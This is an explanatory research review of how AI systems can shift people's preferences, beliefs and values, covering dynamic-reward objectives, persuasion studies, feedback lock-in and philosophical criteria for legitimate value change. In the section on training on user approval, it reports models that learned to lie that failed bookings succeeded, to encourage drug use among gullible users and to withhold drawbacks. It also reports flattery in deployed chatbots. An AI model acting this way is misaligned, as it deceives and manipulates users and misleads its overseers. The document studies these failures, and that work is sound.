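Researchers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each new state, and a fixed reward function that scores every step. The system looks for a policy, or way of choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward over a number of steps called the horizon.

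Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward version adds θ, the person's state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges events. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the probability that action a will move the world from state s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. Because θ can change, the same action can score well with a person on Monday and badly on Friday. The model doesn't specify which score counts, so the designer has to decide.

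In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out hating them, but seeing them makes him a believer until the system stops showing them. He initially scores being shown the theories at −100, but once he believes them he scores it at +100.

Suppose the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that moment. If it influences him at each of ten steps, the first action scores −100 and the other nine score 100 each, for a total of 800. Doing nothing for ten steps would total 100 if each step scored 10, as in a second example that Carroll and colleagues call mathematically identical. The system then gets the higher total by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although the original Bob would score those ten actions at −1,000.

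Concluding from the scores that Bob is better off assumes that a point means the same to both versions of him, which is as hard to establish as a common unit for the dog owner and the parent. If the original Bob had known how the system added up the scores, he could also have rated the first influencing action at −1,000, which would have brought the total down to −100. Bob the believer could then have rated each later one at +200 and brought the total back up to 800, and neither would have any reason to stop making his ratings more extreme.

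Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come close to scoring this way. The reward in these systems is usually a click or another sign of engagement from the user as she is at that moment.

### Holding on to the original preferences

Scoring every step by the preferences Bob had at the start protects him in some cases and traps him in others. If he starts out hating conspiracy theories, the system leaves him alone. If he is already a believer when the system first learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. Even if he recovers by chance, the system will draw him back in because it still uses his old preferences, which is lock-in for one person. Asking him again every month might not help, since he would ask for more conspiracy theories if he had seen nothing else.

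Scoring by initial preferences can also push people away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it until his AI assistant encourages him. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores each step at −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him because his younger self would have approved. Carroll and colleagues show that this rule puts no limit on how miserable a person could become.

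### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | How it judges the system's actions | What it does to Bob, who starts out hating conspiracy theories | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each moment | Makes him a believer | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | By the preferences the person ends up with | Makes him a believer, even with a horizon of one step | Ignores every earlier objection |
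| Initial reward | By the preferences the person started with | Leaves him alone | Locks in early preferences, and can make the later person miserable |
| Natural-shifts reward | By the preferences the person would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives no credit for helping people improve on those preferences, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | By the preferences of the moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Rules out helpful influence, and often leaves little but inaction |
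| Myopic reward | By current preferences, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Misses delayed harm, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on which set the designer picks | Requires someone to pick, and can still push people away from the chosen preferences |
| ParetoUD | By whether every version of the person likes the plan at least as much as inaction | Leaves him alone | Often approves only inaction |

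Final reward sounds sensible because people are often better judges of an experience after it ends. It is also close to the usual form of RLHF, in which raters compare answers after reading them. An answer that flatters the rater or hides information can win by changing her opinion as she reads, which may help explain why language models learn to flatter. RLHF fits final reward only loosely, though, and Carroll and colleagues also list it under myopic reward.

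Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward because it uses one idealised set of preferences to judge everything. Their objection about Derek also applies, since the life that the ideal self ranks highest could turn the actual person into someone who no longer shares the ideal self's preferences.

Carroll and colleagues devised ParetoUD to avoid choosing between versions of a person. It first discards any plan that scores worse than inaction under any of the reward functions the person could come to have. It then selects a remaining plan that no other can improve on for one version of the person without being worse for another. A tutor could pass if the pupil would welcome the lessons both before and after learning from them. But the original Bob objects to every exposure to conspiracy theories, so the only plan that passes for him is to do nothing.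 The constrained objective has a similar fault, allowing only inaction in most of the examples.

The other six objectives can all lead to influence that the person has good reason to reject. Carroll and colleagues used tiny examples and chose the scores to expose faults, so their results show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would in practice.

Their second example shows why a cleverer formula may not solve the problem. Diana is tired and lying on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge at the time, but once she has energy she is glad of it and wants to be nudged whenever she is tired again. Her scores and transitions are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, and a formula that uses only the numbers can't do both. It would need some reason to give one version of a person authority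 over another.

### How far ahead the system plans

Designers can weaken a system's incentive to influence people by shortening its planning horizon. In one example, influencing a user lowers the system's reward by 110 at the first step and raises it by 90 at each later step, compared with leaving the user alone. A system that plans two steps ahead loses 20 by influencing the user, while one that plans three steps ahead gains 70. A short horizon also rules out kinds of influence that take many steps to carry out.

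Carroll and colleagues proved a related result for cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences, the system's actions have predictable effects, and the change in preferences is permanent. If the system can earn a higher average reward from the changed person than it ever could from the original one, real-time reward always favours influencing the person once the time horizon is long enough.

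But a short horizon can also hide the harm that influence does. Clickbait pleases a user for a moment, then leaves her disillusioned with everything the system recommends. A system that plans one step ahead will serve clickbait, whereas one that plans further ahead will avoid it, because her later disappointment lowers its score. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people. A longer horizon corrects only harms that eventually lower the score, and Bob's score never goes down, because he comes to love the conspiracy theories.

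### Opinions, behaviour and values

Studies of real people have to distinguish between changes that Carroll and colleagues combine in θ. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might change her belief by convincing her that the forest is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It might change her value judgement, without misrepresenting the facts, by pressuring her into thinking that economic needs should override protecting nature. Or it might change only her action, if she asks it to write her public comment and sends the result even though it doesn't say what she thinks.

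In the first case she may end up supporting the development while caring about wildlife as much as ever. A survey that asked only whether she supported it would record the same shift in the first two cases. In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) separate gradual changes in beliefs and confidence from changes in behaviour, such as checking facts less often. They suspect that users usually notice neither. Their framework has no separate category for values, and most experiments don't measure values either.

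### Recommendations and writing suggestions

In 2021, Dimitris Kalimeris and co-authors described how a recommender system can amplify a preference. A user who slightly prefers one kind of video sees more of it and comes to like it more, and the system then updates its estimate of her taste and shows her still more. They worked out mathematically when this loop occurs and checked the results in simulations. They assumed that exposure changes taste, so their results don't measure how strong the effect is in real people.

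Experiments on political opinion have found little sign of a strong effect. In 2025, Naijia Liu and co-authors reported on nearly 9,000 people who received either balanced or slanted recommendations on a video site built to resemble YouTube. Even heavily slanted recommendations had only limited effects on their policy opinions. The exposure was brief, so the experiments can't rule out the slow change over years that the amplification model predicts.

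Writing assistants may influence opinion more directly, because they supply words that users adopt as their own. Maurice Jakesch and co-authors tested this in 2023 by having about 1,500 people write a post on whether social media is good for society. Those who used an assistant set up to favour one side wrote posts that leaned towards that side, and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned the same way. The posts might have leaned because accepting a suggestion is easier than typing, but the survey answers suggest that some opinions moved as well. Many people have no firm view on this topic, and that is when choosing or arguing for an answer is most likely to create a preference.

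### Training on users' approval

None of this shows that a system would learn to influence people by itself. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models would do so when rewarded for pleasing users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they trained it to produce more of what these simulated users liked and less of what they disliked.

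Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that it had made the booking, or to ask whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. When users said they wanted to take drugs or steal, it learned to encourage those who would reward encouragement. This happened even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible enough to do so. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and gave everyone else sensible advice.

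Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Replacing up to three-quarters of the training data with standard safety examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful helped more in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings but led it to talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

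In most of these settings, the model exploited users' existing wishes or hid facts from them, without changing what they wanted. The clearest case of influence involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of these users went ahead because they lacked that information. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, because the simulated users enjoyed the harmful choice and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

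They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. Training at those lengths was unstable, so this is weak evidence about whether longer planning encourages manipulation.

Evidence from real users has since given some reason for concern. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after people complained that it flattered them and agreed with nearly everything they said. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Sharma and colleagues found that users of Anthropic's Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, judgements or actions. Training on those ratings without correcting for this would encourage more such conversations.

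Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are harder to exploit individually because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. The model can still learn tricks that work on raters in general.

### Deliberate persuasion

An incentive to influence people matters more if the system is good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared human persuaders with AI systems told to persuade. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their agreement rose about 13 points more after talking to an AI than after a non-political chat. For debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, the difference was about 8 points, although they had chosen the topics and prepared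 for hours.

The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

These results suggest that the AI changed opinions largely by changing people's factual beliefs. If some of the claims were false, a participant may now support something that conflicts with her own values, as in the forest example. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which AI changed people's moral stances, which comes closer to a change of values.

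A separate test measured behaviour, because earlier work had found that AI's effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated. After talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude gave an average of 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, and those who had talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more.

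Most of the effect faded within months. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the opinion studies gave new ratings, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these respondents, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to donate.

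A single conversation therefore seems unlikely to change someone permanently. But many people talk to chatbots every day, and a system that renewed a 13-point effect each week could sustain it even if the effect of each conversation faded. The system in Bob's example also has to keep showing him conspiracy theories to keep him a believer. We can't tell from the follow-up whether the effects of repeated conversations would build on one another or whether people would get used to them.

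### Ordinary conversations

Outside experiments, people usually go to a chatbot for help, and it usually hasn't been told to persuade them. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, a language model read the conversations and rated how far each could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time. That is a fairly loose standard, because the scale had only four levels, from "none" to "severe".

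Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude agreed with users who believed that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them. Risks were concentrated in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

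The study also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written for them. It found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, or roughly 720 and 270 conversations. Some users who had sent Claude's words to someone they cared about later regretted it, feeling that the message "wasn't me". The study found no cases of distorted value judgements.

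This last result is weak evidence that users' values were safe. Sharma and colleagues saw only single conversations, and they expect their figures to be too low because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never go back to tell it. Changes in values are especially hard to detect this way. A user who sends a message she doesn't mean can regret it because she can still compare it with what she cares about. But if her values have changed, she may judge the result by the new ones and see nothing to regret, just as Bob the believer would give the system the highest rating.

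Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with at least a moderate risk also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, whether different people were submitting ratings, or whether users had come to trust Claude with more personal questions. They also couldn't tell what users would have believed or done without Claude. A man who thinks his family is spying on him, for example, may have thought so before he opened the chat. In most of the cases of distorted belief, users themselves sought out the false idea and built on it.

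## Feedback between AI models and whole populations

Studies of individual users usually treat the chatbot as fixed, but developers keep retraining their models on what people write and prefer. If a chatbot has already influenced those people, the next model will learn some of that chatbot's views from them.

Suppose the town's system reports that most residents prefer lawns to meadows. A resident with no firm view assumes that her neighbours have good reasons, so she says in the next survey that she prefers lawns too. The system counts her answer as new support for lawns and reports a larger majority. She and the system each treat what the other reports as independent evidence, though each is partly repeating the other.

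Researchers already know of a simpler loop called model collapse, in which models trained on text from other models lose information about how people write. Developers can guard against it by keeping older data, filtering out machine-written text or paying people for new writing. But as *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out, these measures can't make the writing independent of AI if AI has already shaped the people who write it.

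### Evidence counted more than once

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, turned this loop into a mathematical model. Suppose 100 residents and an AI system are trying to estimate the depth of the pond. The residents talk only to the system, and they repeat three steps:

1. Each resident measures the depth, with some random error, and updates the average of her own measurements.
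2. She tells the system her overall estimate and how confident she is in it. The system multiplies her stated confidence by a trust weight, λ1, and combines all the residents' estimates.
3. The system reports the combined estimate and its confidence. Each resident multiplies that confidence by her own trust weight, λ2, and combines the report with the average of her own measurements. The result is the overall estimate she will give the system next time.

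Confidence here means statistical precision, so two independent measurements justify twice as much confidence as one. In the third step, the resident mistakenly adds the system's report to her own evidence as if it were independent, although the report already includes what she told the system. She then passes her inflated confidence back to the system.

The outcome depends on whether one unit of confidence grows or shrinks as it passes from a resident to the system and back. When a resident states it, the system becomes λ1 units more confident. The system then reports to all N − 1 residents, where N counts the residents and the system together. Each resident becomes λ1 × λ2 units more confident, so one unit has become (N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 units in total. If that number is below 1, the repeated confidence fades and new measurements gradually correct early errors. If it is above 1, the repeated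 confidence grows with every round while new measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so the group soon becomes so sure of its early estimate that later measurements hardly affect it.

With N = 101, the threshold is at λ1 = λ2 = 0.1, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If both weights are 0.11, one unit of confidence grows to 1.21 units after one round and nearly 14,000 after fifty. If both are 0.09, it shrinks to 0.81 after one round and almost nothing after fifty. Lock-in therefore seems to need very little trust, since everyone can discount everyone else's confidence by almost nine-tenths and still cross the threshold.

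Qiu and colleagues conclude that, above the threshold, the group has no chance of settling on the true depth, even though its confidence grows without limit. The average of a resident's own measurements still approaches the true depth, but she gives it less and less weight. The printed theorem refers to this private average, but the proof concerns the combined estimate, which does not settle on the true depth.

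### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem implies that the group won't be exactly right, but it doesn't give the size of the error. If a hundred residents lock in the average of their early measurements, they might be out by only a centimetre.

The low threshold also assumes that the system gives each resident the same weight however many residents there are. If the system divided one unit of trust equally among 100 residents, λ1 would be 0.01, and the product would exceed 1 only if λ2 were above 1, meaning that residents trusted the system more than themselves. A chatbot with millions of users may be closer to this case, because each user contributes very little to its training. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each member of a group less weight as the group gets larger.

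The model also assumes residents never realise that the system's report contains their own earlier estimates. A resident who knew this could give the report less weight. The model doesn't include anyone from outside the loop either, such as a surveyor whose measurement everyone would accept. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from human data, as forces that could prevent lock-in, but leave open how strong they are. They extend the theorem to trust that changes over time, provided it changes slowly and the product stays above 1. This extension doesn't cover residents who notice a problem and abruptly stop trusting the system.

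The model therefore shows how a population could lock in a mistake, but it doesn't establish the broader hypothesis that feedback between people and AI will eventually lead populations to false beliefs.

### Opinions with no correct answer

Whether children should be free to take risks at the pond is partly a question of values, unlike the pond's depth, which is a fact. If that question has no correct answer, residents' opinions aren't measurements of anything and the group can't settle on a false one. Part of the argument still applies, because the number of residents who reached their opinion independently is a fact, and the loop can lead both the system and the residents to overestimate it.

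An AI system can also shift a population's opinions when nobody is estimating anything. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied AI tools that edit what people write to each other. They asked nine language models to improve social media posts on contested topics without changing the meaning, and used classifiers to score each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The edits tended to push posts in consistent directions, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. Models from different developers showed largely similar biases.

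In their mathematical model, each person keeps averaging her original opinion with the opinions she reads, which the AI has edited. Suppose everyone gives 20 per cent of the weight to her original opinion and has equal influence on others, and the AI moves every opinion a tenth of the way towards 0.8. If the average original opinion is 0.4, one round of editing raises it to 0.44. People then absorb the edited opinions and write new posts, which the AI edits again. The average eventually settles at about 0.51. The total shift is nearly three times that of a single edit, and a population that leaned against something now leans slightly in favour.

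The final shift depends heavily on how much weight people give their original opinions. If everyone gave their original opinion at least half the weight, the shift would be smaller than the effect of one edit. This kind of amplification is therefore more dangerous for questions people have barely considered than for values they hold firmly.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, but assigned the users' opinions and how firmly they held them. In these simulations, 60 per cent of users had a language model edit all their posts. In the most extreme case, average opinion on abortion shifted by 8.9 times the effect of one edit.

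A platform can change the direction of such a bias with a single instruction. The social network X has a feature in which the chatbot Grok explains other people's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced this feature for 78 posts about abortion and found that 35 per cent of Grok's claims supported the post's position when the post was pro-choice, compared with more than half when it was pro-life. When they removed a guideline that told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

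### Simulated and real users

Qiu and colleagues also ran the loop with language models in place of people. They gave 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano opinions from an online debating forum on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy, playing an expert, read these opinions and announced a view. The 100 copies then updated their opinions, and the process repeated. On each of the four topics tested, opinions started out divided but ended up close together near one end of a scale from 0 to 1, at about 0.1 or 0.9.

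The instructions probably contributed to this result, because they described the authority as having expertise and required the agents to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words without calling the issue complex. A person could have stayed undecided. The agents also received no new evidence. Copies of one model are also likely to agree more readily than a hundred different people.

For evidence about real people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT models over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages, because variety should fall as a population approaches lock-in. It fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the team included ideas of every kind, variety fell for both models, but it rose for GPT-3.5 Turbo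 once they removed messages that looked automated.

If the loop reduces variety, the decline should speed up when a model trained on newer human data replaces an older one. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three replacement dates the team could examine, though other measures gave mixed results for one of the three. The team also followed the most active 1 per cent of users and found less variety after replacements on all six measures, but only two of those results were statistically significant. Among less active users, those who used the chatbot more raised a wider variety of ideas. This may be because newcomers keep finding new uses for it, or because people who find it less useful leave early.

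Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why variety dropped when new versions arrived. A new model could change what people ask about because it is better at some tasks, even if it learned nothing from users. The measure of variety mainly tracks which ideas people mention, so two users who discuss abortion can look similar even if they hold opposite views.

People who all use the same tool can also become more alike, even if the tool never learns from them. Qiu and colleagues cite studies in which people who used language models produced less varied ideas and writing as a group. Reviews of the older research on recommender systems have not settled whether those systems create echo chambers.

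### How people learn a model's bias

Researchers can track a bias in the laboratory as it passes from people to a model and back. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers gave that answer 65 per cent of the time.

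A new group then did the same task. They answered "more sad" 50 per cent of the time before they saw any of the model's answers. They judged 300 more sets, seeing the model's answer to each one after giving their own. Their first answers to these sets were "more sad" 56 per cent of the time on average, and 61 per cent in the last block of trials. They couldn't have copied these answers, because they hadn't yet seen the model's answer for that set, so they had learned its bias.

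The bias did not grow when people replaced the model. A second group studied the first group's answers and then answered "more sad" 55 per cent of the time, a rate not significantly different from the first group's. A third group saw the second group's answers, and the share of "more sad" answers barely changed, from 50.6 to 51.5 per cent.

Part of the difference comes from how models handle inconsistent data. When Glickman and Sharot trained the model on nearly perfect answers with a 3-point lean towards "more sad", it showed a 3-point bias. When they trained it on random answers with the same lean, it answered "more sad" every time. A model that can't predict individual answers makes the fewest errors by always giving the more common one. Something similar could happen with values. If raters split 53 to 47 on a question for reasons the model can't detect, a model trained to give the most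 likely answer will give the majority's answer every time.

People also gave more weight to answers they believed came from an AI. They changed their own answer 33 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed, but only 11 per cent of the time when another person did. When Glickman and Sharot labelled human answers as coming from an AI, the 11 per cent figure rose to 32 per cent.

The same kind of influence can also improve people's judgement. In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points, so they picked up less than a tenth of its error. In a longer follow-up, participants' bias reached 5.0 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more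 than the biased one, though the two had equal measured influence.

These tasks had correct answers, and most people have no stake in how a set of faces looks. Glickman and Sharot came closer to social attitudes in a further experiment, which showed participants pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, which depicted 85 per cent of them as white men. These participants became more likely to pick a white man as the probable financial manager, while those who had seen abstract patterns did not.

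The face experiment covered only one round of the feedback loop. Its results are consistent with small biases growing over repeated rounds, but testing that would require training a second model on the last group's answers and checking whether the bias kept growing.

### When circumstances change

A single AI system that talks to everyone can make people more alike. A personal assistant that learns from only one user is less likely to do that, but it could keep her attached to values she would otherwise have outgrown. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) models this possibility.

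The simulation has 1,000 people, each with an assistant. Sixty numbers represent a person's values, 40 for values relevant to the whole society and 20 for values specific to her community. Another set of numbers represents the values that would serve her best in current conditions, which change slowly and sometimes jump. At each step, her values change through random exploration, her neighbours' values, what she learns from conditions around her, and a pull towards her assistant's picture of her. That picture is a moving average of her past values, so it lags behind her current ones.

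Tomašev and colleagues call the strength of the assistant's pull, α, "alignment strength". It is closer to influence, and they acknowledge that this isn't the usual meaning of alignment. If conditions change at a steady speed v, a person with no neighbours lags behind by v × (α + r) / (r × w), where r is how fast the assistant updates its picture of her and w is how fast she learns from conditions. At the default settings (v = 0.002, r = 0.1 and w = 0.05), she lags by 0.04 without the assistant's pull, by 0.08 when α is 0.1 and by 0.24 when α is 0.5. If the assistant updates five times as fast, the lag at α = 0.5 falls to 0.08.

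Sudden changes have a similar effect. After a large jump in conditions, a population with α at 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α at 0.5 was still badly adapted when the simulation ended 120 steps later. The second population would eventually catch up if conditions stayed the same. By the model's equations at default settings, people close half the gap in about 25 steps when α is 0.1 and about 80 when it is 0.5. They keep using their assistants throughout, because use depends on how well an assistant matches its user, not on whether either suits the new conditions. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

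The delay can spread to institutions if they follow what people value. Suppose institutions move towards people's values as fast as people learn from conditions. Society then changes at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. The assistants' pull lowers that fraction to a third when α is 0.1, and to a seventh when α is 0.5.

Strong influence between neighbours causes a different problem. If two communities would do best with values of +1 and −1, enough social pressure brings both close to 0, which suits neither. Personal assistants don't cause this, because in stable conditions each one comes to match its user's values and then stops shifting them. But assistants that also promote values chosen by their developer would move everyone towards the same values, even if neighbours had little influence on one another.

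Tomašev and colleagues suggest adaptive assistants, each of which would influence its user less when her values fit conditions badly and return to normal once she had adjusted. In their simulation, this freed users from their old values after conditions suddenly changed. It worked better when the assistant also updated its model of the user faster, because otherwise she drifted back towards her old values when the assistant's influence returned to normal. Tomašev and colleagues accept that, in practice, an assistant could only estimate from indirect signs which values currently suit its user.

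For simplicity, the model also assumes that everyone has an assistant, that all the assistants work the same way, and that nobody is born or dies, although new generations bring about much of the change in a society's values. The assistants know nothing about current conditions, so they can only pull people towards the past. This is largely why Tomašev and colleagues can prove that, under steady change, a stronger fixed pull always makes people worse off. A real assistant could tell its user what had changed and help her adapt sooner.

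Finally, Tomašev and colleagues assume in their model that adapting to current conditions is good for people. They acknowledge that some changes are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights, and that an assistant anchored to older values might then protect its user. Their adaptive assistant would instead weaken its support for the user's old values just when the pressure to abandon them was greatest.

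## Telling drift from legitimate change

An assistant that gives less weight to a user's old values may be helping her adapt or helping her lose values she would have been right to keep. Its designers need a way to tell drift from legitimate change. The working definition of drift depends on what people would endorse, but it leaves open when to ask them, and their answer can depend on the timing. For example, a convert usually approves of his conversion, though it might have horrified him a year earlier.

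Nora Ammann calls this the value change problem. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She reasons that people's values are malleable, that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence them. The argument also appears in the workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. Designers can't solve the problem by keeping everyone's values as they are, since that would prevent legitimate changes too.

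### Five criteria

A change in someone's values might count as legitimate if:

- her earlier self would endorse it, meaning that she would have approved beforehand if someone had described the change to her accurately;
- her later self does endorse it, meaning that she is glad afterwards that it happened;
- both selves endorse it;
- the process was sound, meaning that she had the relevant facts, nobody coerced or manipulated her, and she could have stopped or turned back;
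- her new values are in fact better than her old ones, whatever she thinks of them.

Judging whether a change is legitimate requires looking at the whole episode, including what caused the change and how the person lives afterwards. A young man might accept a poet's life that made him miserable, yet be dismayed to hear that he would stop caring about poems. The dynamic-reward model of Carroll and colleagues can't express this difference directly, because people in it score a system's actions but not the change from one set of preferences to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest that scoring these changes too could help capture what makes influence legitimate.

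People can also stop wanting something without changing their values. Parfit (1984) recalls in *Reasons and Persons* that from the age of 7 to 24 he wanted most to be a poet. He later lost the desire, but never decided that poetry was less worthwhile.

### Four hard cases

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagined a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it. In middle age his ideals do fade, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

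In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Derek wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy, but hates the life once he has it. In another case, someone talks a man into a conspiracy theory he would once have found absurd. In a third, a slaveholder comes to believe that slavery is wrong.

| Criterion | Russian who loses his ideals | Poet who comes to hate the life | Man talked into a conspiracy theory | Slaveholder who rejects slavery |
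|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier self endorses | Drift | Legitimate | Drift | Drift |
| Later self endorses | Legitimate | Drift | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| Both endorse | Drift | Drift | Drift | Drift |
| Sound process | Legitimate, if nothing clouded his judgement | Legitimate, if he knew the risk and could quit | Drift, if the persuader misled him | Legitimate, if evidence and argument changed his mind |
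| Better values | Disputed | Unclear | Drift | Legitimate |

The Russian, the conspiracy theorist and the slaveholder all objected to their changes beforehand and approved of them afterwards. A system that only asked people whether they endorsed a change would have to treat all three alike, though hardly anyone thinks that rejecting slavery is like falling for a conspiracy theory. In the table, the system asks people as they actually are. An idealised version of the slaveholder might endorse his change in advance, depending on how the system idealises him.

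### Asking the earlier self

A person's earlier judgement is a useful safeguard against manipulation, because a system can't change what they thought last year. If someone objected to conspiracy theories before a system drew them in, that objection still counts, however much they come to enjoy their new beliefs.

The same safeguard also protects people's mistakes. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man already approves of unhealthy ways of thinking when he starts using a therapy chatbot, and the safeguard would protect those ways of thinking.

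Moral beliefs raise a further difficulty. Suppose the slaveholder learns that in ten years he will think slavery is wrong. If he expects that later belief to be mistaken, he will want to prevent the change. If he expects it to be better justified than his present one, then by Parfit's reasoning he has in effect already changed his mind. Either way, he never approves of the change while he still supports slavery. He could agree to a procedure, such as listening to enslaved people and accepting whatever he then believes, but he would be endorsing it without knowing the result.

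The philosopher L. A. Paul raised another problem in her 2014 book on transformative experience. Having a child, for example, can teach someone things she couldn't have learned any other way and also change what she cares about. She doesn't know beforehand what being this child's parent will be like, so she can't work out how much she will value it, and her approval or refusal is partly a guess.

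She can ask other parents. They can't convey the experience, but she can use their reports to estimate how likely she is to be glad of it, then weigh the possibilities as she would in any other uncertain choice. Paul objects that someone who chooses this way is no longer deciding authentically, from her own point of view. That is a real loss, but if she ignored the reports she would be choosing with less information.

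### Asking the later self, or both

A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that steers people without removing any options, such as listing healthy food first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a later-self test, which a nudge passes if the person would approve of it afterwards, given all the relevant evidence, time to reflect and freedom from irrational thinking (Pettigrew 2022, *Nudging for changing selves*).

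These conditions help with the conspiracy theorist, who might abandon the theory if he saw all the evidence, but not with someone who already has her facts right. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a man prefers to stay childless but knows that if he adopted a child, he would love it and be glad. If the government nudged him into adopting, he would approve afterwards, so the nudge would pass. Paul and Sunstein raised this objection themselves. The nudge seems wrong because it serves a goal he didn't have, and he later judges it by that goal, which the nudge itself gave him.

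Pettigrew adapts a starker example from Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus that would very probably give a child conceived now an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love that child and be glad she didn't wait, but this is a poor reason not to wait. People also don't always judge better as they get older. Parfit remarks that many poets make worse selections with each new edition of their *Selected Poems*.

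Requiring both selves to agree would block these nudges, but it would also classify all four changes in the table as drift, including the slaveholder's. Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD objective is too strict for the same reason.

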